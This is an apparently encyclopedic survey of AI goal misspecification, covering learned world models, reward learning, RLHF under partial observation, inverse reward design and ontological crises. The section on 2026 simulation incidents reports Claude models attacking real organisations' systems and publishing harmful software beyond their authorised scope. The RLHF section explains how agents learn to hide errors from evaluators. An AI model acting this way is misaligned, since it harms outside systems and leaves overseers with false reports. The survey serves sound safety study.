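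When a planner exploits errors in a learned model, researchers call it model exploitation. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found movements that stopped the monsters in the model from firing, but these movements did not work in the real game.

### Whether capable agents fill the gap

One reply is that an agent with such a poor model wouldn't be very capable. To achieve difficult goals, it would have to discover sunlight or mould for itself. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this reply.

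The setting is an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent observes the full state, can get from any state to any other, and faces transition probabilities that never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Its choices must not be random, but its design and training are otherwise unrestricted.

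Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that a fixed procedure can use the agent's choices alone to produce an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure offers the agent a series of bets. In each one, the agent will try the action many times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the next state occurs at most k times, or that it occurs more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If P is 0.3 and there are 100 tries, the agent should switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 30, so the switching point gives an estimate of P.

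An agent that can achieve long sequences of subgoals must have information about how its environment works, whether or not its designers gave it an explicit model. But the theorem allows large relative errors for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.3. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.005, nearly five times the probability. A competent agent might therefore treat a rare frost as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities.

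A test of the procedure used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random movements, and those with more data could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict.

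Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and they list hidden common causes, limited data and the openness of the real world among the obstacles. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. An agent can also achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other, although it would need to know this to adapt to a new environment.

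The theorem assumes the agent sees everything, so hidden variables are a further problem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random, provided δ is below 1/2. But the goals must still refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if they refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

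Omissions matter most for things that people value but the agent's goals leave out. Suppose two greenhouses differ only in how quickly pumping lowers the neighbours' wells, and the wells never affect temperature, water or yield. Any policy that is optimal for goals about those three variables in one greenhouse is also optimal in the other. Nobody could work out from the agent's choices how quickly the wells fall, and neither the agent nor a value-equivalent model needs to track them. Greater capability should therefore help with missing causes that affect the agent's goals, but it gives no assurance that the agent will protect things people value that its goals omit.

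### The simulation incidents of 2026

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also doesn't show that an agent will use what it knows. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

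Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Its July report had suggested that the models had a wrong world model and attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated only 1 per cent as evidence of the real internet. Part of this gap may arise because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, whereas the original model did not address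 this in 27 per cent of cases. But in the other 72 per cent, it described what it saw as part of the simulation.

Mythos 5 therefore had the concept of a real internet and could recognise the signs of one, so its model of the situation did not lack a variable in the way that the controller's model lacks sunlight. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned its original route only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

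The mistaken-belief explanation fits a second case better. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so no observation can count against it, and the model's conclusion depends on its starting belief. The evidence in this case was less balanced. Separate copies of the model judged that 66 per cent of it indicated a real system, while the model during the incident judged that 31 per cent did. The model's stated belief affected its actions. It stopped attacking in every rerun where Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none where the statement described a simulation.

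This model's behaviour also resembles the optimizer's curse. In reruns with unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. If it mistakes real systems for simulated ones 5 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, then examining 50 real systems gives it a 92 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. It will then attack a system it has misjudged.

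Omission explains the most in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. The instructions for these tests didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Even so, it had almost never questioned its assumption, and Anthropic considers the attack reckless.

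These findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models. The reruns used simulated responses, and language models classified the results. Anthropic has engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

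Supplying the missing instruction helped only briefly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40 per cent.

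## Learning goals from people with features missing

Designers who can't write down everything people value can have a system infer it from what people do, an approach called reward learning. The system might watch someone carry out the task (a demonstration), detect someone pushing it off its planned course (a correction), or record which of two results someone prefers (a comparison). It then looks for the objective that best explains the behaviour. One well-studied form is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions over many steps.

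A system that learns goals from people can only find objectives it can represent. In much of this research, an objective is a weighted sum of features from a fixed list, and the system learns the weights. If the list leaves out something people care about, the system has to explain their behaviour using only the features on the list.

### A detour around a seedbed

Reward learning also needs a model of how people choose. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually pick good options and pick an option less often the worse it is. If option c has cost C(c), the probability that a person chooses it is

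P(c) = e^(−βC(c)) / Σ e^(−βC(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option the person has. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose a robot carries trays across the greenhouse, and the grower shows it the way. The direct route is 10 metres long, runs beside a heater for 4 of those metres, and crosses a newly sown seedbed. The grower takes a 14-metre detour only to avoid the seedbed, but the detour also avoids the heater. The robot's feature list contains only the length of a route and the number of metres beside the heater.

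The robot considers two hypotheses. If only length matters, the direct route costs 10 and the detour 14. If each metre beside the heater is as bad as two extra metres of walking, the direct route costs 18 and the detour still costs 14. With β = 0.5, the grower has a 12 per cent chance of taking the detour under the first hypothesis and an 88 per cent chance under the second. One demonstration of the detour therefore multiplies the odds of the heater hypothesis by 7.4, and three multiply them by about 400.

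The robot is now almost certain, wrongly, that people want it to avoid the heater. The demonstrated detour avoided both the heater and the seedbed, and the robot attributed it to the heater. In a greenhouse with the heater elsewhere, it will roll straight over the seedbed and make needless detours around heaters. Repeating the demonstration in the same greenhouse only makes the robot more confident in its mistake.

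In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop, so it could not represent the distance to the person. From one starting position, some people's routes also stayed clear of the laptop. Given one of these routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

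Corrections can mislead a robot in the same way. When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, a standard method changes the weight of every listed feature in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. When a person turned a tilted cup upright, a robot with no feature for the cup's angle changed the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate.

### Misreading how people choose

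A learner with a complete list of features can still infer the wrong goal if it misjudges what people know, plan or are able to do. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A system that assumes the person knew would infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

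They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random errors was very confident that she didn't care about the task. One that allowed for procrastination never became confident of this.

Better predictions don't necessarily correct such errors. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that models the goal could do better, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Steinhardt and Evans accept that, in practice, the way someone studies, for example, may reveal what they are studying for, but they doubt that such evidence will always be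 enough to favour the right explanation.

The sum in the Boltzmann formula is another source of error, because computing it requires knowing which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two wrongly infers that they like flashy packaging. Similarly, if a locked gate blocks the direct route through the greenhouse, the detour is the grower's only option and gives no evidence about heaters. A robot that doesn't know about the gate will still multiply its odds by 7.4, and so misjudge the grower's goal.

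Freedman and colleagues tested the effects of such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured how much value the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
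| Some of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm, but a few did a lot of harm. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot didn't know about the worse routes and assumed the person could have taken better ones. It therefore concluded that the person had picked the worst route on purpose, and learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

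Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, which makes this reversal less likely. But they chose most of their sets at random, and in the one case they based on a realistic human bias, assuming an extra option did harm. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and lost 0.67.

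*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which wrong assumptions about how people choose still let a learner with unlimited data find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality only needs people to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But if its learned reward function has to rank every policy correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong value of the Boltzmann parameter β.

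None of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount rate or wrong predictions about the effects of actions. Suppose a grower leaves a crop for a week because it will grow from 100 kilograms to 105, and values next week's tomatoes at 99 per cent of this week's. A learner that assumes 90 per cent values the later crop at only 94.5, so it can explain the grower's choice only by inferring some other benefit of waiting. Similarly, a controller whose model omits mould predicts that misting will increase the crop, so when the grower refuses to mist, it may infer that the grower dislikes misting itself.

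These results treat any difference in the best policies as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between reward functions, which is zero only if both rank all policies identically. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both papers assume that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, so they don't cover the seedbed, where even a perfect model of the grower's choices would leave the robot without the right objective.

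### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the system to score well on that model. The system may have all the relevant information while the person judging it does not. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gave the example of someone who asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only a reservation and gives it a thumbs up.

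Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let G be the true value of a course of events. The evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the whole by its average value under that belief, G_obs. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it trains the system to maximise G_obs. The difference between G_obs and G is called the overestimation error when G_obs is higher and the underestimation error when it is lower.

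Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained policy causes more overestimation on average and looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification means that the trained policy causes less underestimation on average but has a lower true value.

They prove that the trained policy must show at least one of these failures if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees and no policy both looks best and is truly best. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

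Suppose an AI agent has to install a program, and the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 8, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −6. The agent's true expected value is 1.5 if it shows errors and 1 if it hides them. But an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks the agent probably never tried, which is worth 0, and gives a hidden failure a probability of only 10 per cent. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −0.6 and hiding errors at 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.7, which is more than the 1.5 for showing them. Training then teaches the agent to hide errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. The agent would learn to show errors only if the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability above 83 per cent. When Lang and colleagues simulated a similar case, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory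 predicted.

A suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification instead. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the evaluator takes silence as a sign of neglect, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

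One possible remedy is to have the learning algorithm account for what the evaluator saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the agent learned the best policy in three. They attributed one of the three to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't contain enough information to determine the true objective. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The learner can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases from the evaluator's choices, and it could wrongly give a very high value to successes in which the agent was prepared to hide errors.

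The remedy also requires knowing what each evaluator believes, which is difficult outside a simulation. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback contains enough information, small errors about these beliefs cause only small errors in the learned objective.

The simulations were deliberately simple, but there is also evidence from trained language models. Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had a partial view or little time. Dragan described a study in which RLHF raised human evaluators' ratings of a model while its actual performance got worse.

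### Noticing that no feature fits

A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. Suppose that in another greenhouse the heater stands beside the detour, and the grower again walks around the seedbed. The direct route is now 10 metres long and doesn't pass the heater, while the detour is 14 metres long and runs beside the heater for 4 metres. With β = 0.5, the probability that the grower takes the detour is 12 per cent if only length matters and 0.25 per cent if the heater matters too. Both are well below the 50 per cent expected from random choice, which suggests that the list is missing a feature.

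Bobu and colleagues make this kind of comparison by having the robot estimate β along with the weights. Three such demonstrations favour β = 0 over β = 0.5 by 74 to 1, even under the better hypothesis. At β = 0 every set of weights gives the same prediction, so the robot has no reason to change its weights. It can ignore the demonstration, or stop and ask what the grower meant.

For corrections, the method compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features on the robot's list by the same amount. A much harder push than necessary suggests that the person was trying to change something else. In a study with 12 participants, the method reduced errors when people corrected something missing from the list. When the feature was on the list, the method's extra caution made no significant difference.

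But low confidence is an unreliable sign of a missing feature. In the first greenhouse, the heater hypothesis explains the detour well, so the robot's confidence stays high and it never notices that a feature is missing. The people whose routes happened to avoid the laptop misled the robot arm in the same way. Adding the other participants' demonstrations lowered its confidence, because some of their routes ignored the laptop. Confidence can also be low when nothing is missing. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score for lowering it immediately. A single demonstration therefore seemed to fit the feature poorly, even though the feature was on the robot's list.

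Even correctly detecting that a feature is missing doesn't show which feature to add. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the method for corrections, argues that a robot should ideally identify missing features and keep adding them to its model, but notes that a single correction provides very little data for this, given how many features could be missing.

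Designers might therefore include more features than they expect to need. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives orders from an imperfect person and can either follow them or act on its own estimate of what the person wants. When the robot's model included irrelevant extra features, it followed orders more often than with the correct features, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than the robot that always obeyed.

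Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether it would have chosen the same action using weights estimated from that order alone. If its list of features is complete, the actions should nearly always match, because some set of weights usually makes the ordered action the best one. If they often differ, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when they weren't.

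However, a longer list of features makes omissions harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that can represent more objectives is more likely to find one that explains the person's behaviour by accident. Only a larger and more varied set of demonstrations can then expose the mistake. Extra features are still worth including, because one of them may be the one that matters, but a good fit should count as weaker evidence when the list is long.

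### Treating the written objective as evidence

A robot can also learn from an objective that its designers have written down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that objective as evidence about what the designers want, not as a definition of it. The paper assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the setting they had in mind, so an objective reveals little about situations that never arose in that setting.

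Let w̃ be the weights the designers wrote and w the true ones. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that result when a robot pursues w̃ in the training setting, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability that designers with true weights w would write w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where β now measures how good they are at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

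where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every objective the designers might have written.

In the main example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and there is none in the training setting. The lava entry in φ̃ is therefore zero whatever objective she writes, so the true weight of lava has no effect on the exponential or on Z. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change. A robot that took the objective literally would treat the missing lava weight as zero.

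Even if the robot is uncertain about lava, it may still cross it when maximizing its expected score. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, and the weight of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A straight path takes 10 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes 14. The average lava weight is zero, so the straight path has an expected score of −10, compared with −14 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best score under the worst plausible weights. The straight path then scores −30, so the robot takes the detour.

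"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in grid worlds where the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took the objective literally could head for these squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors classified as one.

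In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designers' objective was a formula fitted directly to these numbers, the cautious robot still largely avoided the lava. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

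The classifier acts like the map φ, since it gives lava and the target the same label. Inverse reward design can help when designers forget to value something that the robot's inputs still distinguish. If the greenhouse controller had a gauge for the water table, and the level had never changed in training, the controller could be unsure how much the level mattered and avoid lowering it. Without the gauge, the controller would have no input for the level, so it could not be unsure how much the level mattered.

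A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designers follow-up questions would be key to solving this. Their version also requires the true objective to be close to some weighted sum of the robot's features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this requirement by allowing any set of possible objectives for which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate objective for each of several environments, then combines these as evidence about a single true objective. This made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance, but the separate objectives can't provide evidence about a hazard absent from all the environments.

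By 2024, Dragan, who had worked on the lava example, still considered hazards that never appear in training a problem for reward models. She thought that tracking uncertainty about the reward would help with accidental correlations but not with consistently biased feedback. Her view of missing concepts had changed. She had once worried that a cleaning robot would knock down a house of cards because its model left out the fact that people valued it. Language models now contained such knowledge, but developers had no reliable way to turn it into an objective. When she asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness was too hard to achieve, it answered no if it also had to explain why, and yes if it could only say yes or no.

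## Goals whose terms disappear when the model changes

An agent that keeps learning may discover an omitted variable and adopt a model that predicts better. Its goal still uses the terms of the old model, however, and the new one may not contain them. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms in it move. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer assigns a value to anything in the model.

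The crisis follows from a view that *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls reductive utility, in which a utility function assigns a number to each possible physical configuration of the universe. When the physics changes, so does the set of possible configurations, and the old function has no numbers for the new ones. The agent also has to decide how probable the new configurations are, but that is a separate problem about belief.

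### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has.

This goal avoids most of the difficulties with human values because it has one attribute and a precise definition. Unlimited computing power removes the need for a simplified model. In an "unreflective" version of the problem, the computer is also outside the universe it acts on and meets no similar agents, so it doesn't have to model itself. With these simplifications, Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which means making the goal refer to the right things in whatever model the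 agent comes to use.

Suppose the designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. Their agent's model treats carbon as a basic kind of object, and its goal counts carbon objects attached to exactly four others. Experiments then show that atoms have parts. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Yudkowsky's AI alignment website Arbital, discusses several ways to keep the goal working.

The designers could allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of basic atoms, so that the agent can always count diamonds. But the simplest such hypothesis that fits the new experiments is that a gigantic computer, built of basic atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation, and nobody knows what it would do in the real one.

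An agent that believed in nuclear physics but gave every nuclear world the same utility would behave the same way. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that the world is nuclear. One plan would make a million tonnes of diamond in a nuclear world, and another would make a gram of diamond in a world of basic atoms. The nuclear worlds add the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so the agent chooses the second plan.

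The designers could instead reward the agent when its camera shows diamonds, since camera images keep their meaning when the physics changes. The agent would then arrange for the camera to show pictures of diamonds. De Blanc similarly rejects goals about sensor readings because people care about the changes an agent makes to its environment.

An agent that considered every computable hypothesis, as AIXI does, would get the right physics. But each hypothesis would be an arbitrary program that predicts sensor readings, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside it. Finding a human concept in a learned model is a problem even if the model never changes.

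Today's designers could fix this example by writing nuclear and quantum physics into the goal. But the same problem could recur, because physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

The agent could also ask its programmers what to do. Arbital warns that if the agent's definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the same discovery leaves it unsure where to find one. A commenter on the page objects that any realistic agent would learn from experience what a programmer is, and could repeat that learning after its model of physics changed. The commenter suspects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it.

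This objection is persuasive against definitions that name basic particles. A person who learned the word "diamond" from examples can still use it after hearing about protons. But learning from examples doesn't settle new cases. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can ask whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but only because he already knew about neutrons. Designers who knew only about atoms could not have answered the question in advance.

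According to Arbital, such changes would probably begin well before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would revise these models whenever it found a more efficient representation.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc gives a procedure that automatically translates a goal from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and the agent receives sensor readings that depend only on the current state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state, with one column for each current state. A single matrix A lists the probabilities of the sensor readings, also with one column for each current state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

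1. Define a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the reverse. (De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, although it need not be an exact inverse.)
2. Use each model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The combined matrix ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. The sensor predictions A₀φ and A₁ψ should likewise be close to A₁ and A₀.
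3. Choose the φ and ψ that minimise the total mismatch, Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ), where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

The sensor terms in step 3 follow de Blanc's prose explanation rather than his printed formula, because the formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes.

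In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other squares have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the best maps by starting from random values and improving them in small steps. The search found several local optima, and the table shows the best result from ten runs. The last column adds a second goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

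| New square | Old square under φ | Utility, original goal | Utility, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The translated goal is to stand at the new right end, as most people would expect. The procedure finds this goal because the agent's sensors identify the ends in both models.

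The maps are much less accurate in the middle. If the agent moves right from new square 3, it always reaches square 4. The simulation through the old model gives square 4 a probability of 36 per cent and the right end 50 per cent, because a corridor of four squares can't reproduce the timing of one with five. This prediction adds about 1.5 bits to the mismatch.

### Where the procedure is arbitrary

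The right translation of a goal can depend on why the goal was set, but the procedure chooses the maps without using the goal. De Blanc wanted them to depend only on the structure of the two models. De Blanc mentions, as a less plausible answer, that the agent might stand one step short of the new right end. This would be right if the designers had wanted the agent beside a lamp on the fourth square from the left. In a variant from *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), the agent moves along one row of a grid and discovers that a different row extends one square further. The "right end" could then be the end of its own row or the extra square in the other row, which it can't reach.

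Several maps between the old and new models may also fit their structure equally well. Suppose an agent lives in a ring of four identical squares, where it can move in either direction and its sensors always give the same reading. Its goal is to stand on one particular square. If the new model is an exact copy of the old one, the identity map and the rotations by one, two or three squares all have zero mismatch, so the procedure could send the agent to any of the four squares.

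The second goal in the table shows another arbitrary choice. In the old model, each step to the right added 1. In the new one, de Blanc's translation makes the two outer steps add 1 each and the two inner steps add 0.5 each. Equal steps would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, and nothing in the old goal settles which is right. The choice matters if, for example, the agent can either have square 2 for certain or take a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the right end and a 70 per cent chance of the left end. The gamble is worth 0.9 under both sets of values. An agent using de Blanc's translation prefers square 2, which is worth 1, but with equal steps square 2 is worth only 0.75, so the agent would prefer the gamble.

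The mismatch also counts every state and action equally, including states the agent will never visit. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It requires both models to have the same sensors, actions and time steps, and it doesn't cover continuous models.

### Refinement

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Whether the old goal determines the new one depends largely on what happened to the old states when the model changed.

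In a refinement, one old state splits into several new ones. De Blanc's averaging then gives each new state the value of the old state it came from, but other translations fit the old goal equally well. Suppose the greenhouse controller's goal gives each kilogram of tomatoes a value of 1, and a better model separates sound tomatoes from mouldy ones. In the past, 90 per cent of the crop was sound. One translation values every kilogram at 1 and another values a sound kilogram at 1.11 and a mouldy one at 0, but both give past crops the same total value.

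The two translations give different results once the controller can change the mixture. Suppose misting gives 100 kilograms, half of them mouldy, and keeping the air dry gives 90 sound kilograms. The first translation scores misting at 100 and dry air at 90, while the second scores them at 56 and 100. The grower would presumably choose the second translation, but nothing in the old goal favours it.

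In *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), Franklin, Gorman and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering. Their example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked while a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Heart transplants separated these features, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Franklin and colleagues argue that nearly all human concepts, apart from mathematical ones, refer to sets of correlated features that can separate in this way.

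Pärnpuu considers a refinement easiest when a bridge law connects the two models, such as the law that heat is the motion of molecules. Other terms refer to things that take many physical forms. Pain may involve different brain states in humans and chimpanzees, so an agent that learned one pattern of brain activity could miss the rest. Even a perfect bridge law shows only which new states fall under the old term, not whether people would value them all equally. Arbital makes this point about chimpanzees, which have some of a typical person's mental abilities but not others. Redefining "person" in terms of those abilities would mean making a value judgment about how much chimpanzees matter.

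*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies a case in which an old term is certain to survive. It compares two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, such as two distant portions of a gas. In each model, latent variables account for everything the portions have in common, so once these variables are known, observing one portion reveals nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the old latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new ones exactly when each portion alone determines the old one.

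Temperature meets this condition in a gas at equilibrium, because it can be determined from either portion. The new model's latent variables must contain any information the portions share, so they must contain the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because if one portion didn't determine the old variable, the new model could use that portion's detailed state as its latent variable, and the old variable couldn't be recovered from it.

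A goal about temperature can therefore carry over exactly. Small departures from the conditions cause only small uncertainty about the old variable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could use concepts that ours cannot express. However, the two models must make the same predictions about the things compared, although they can disagree about everything else. The agent may also create conditions in which the term no longer applies. If it heats half the gas to 30 degrees and cools the other half to 10, the gas no longer has a single temperature, and a goal of keeping it at 20 degrees becomes ambiguous.

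### Merger and replacement

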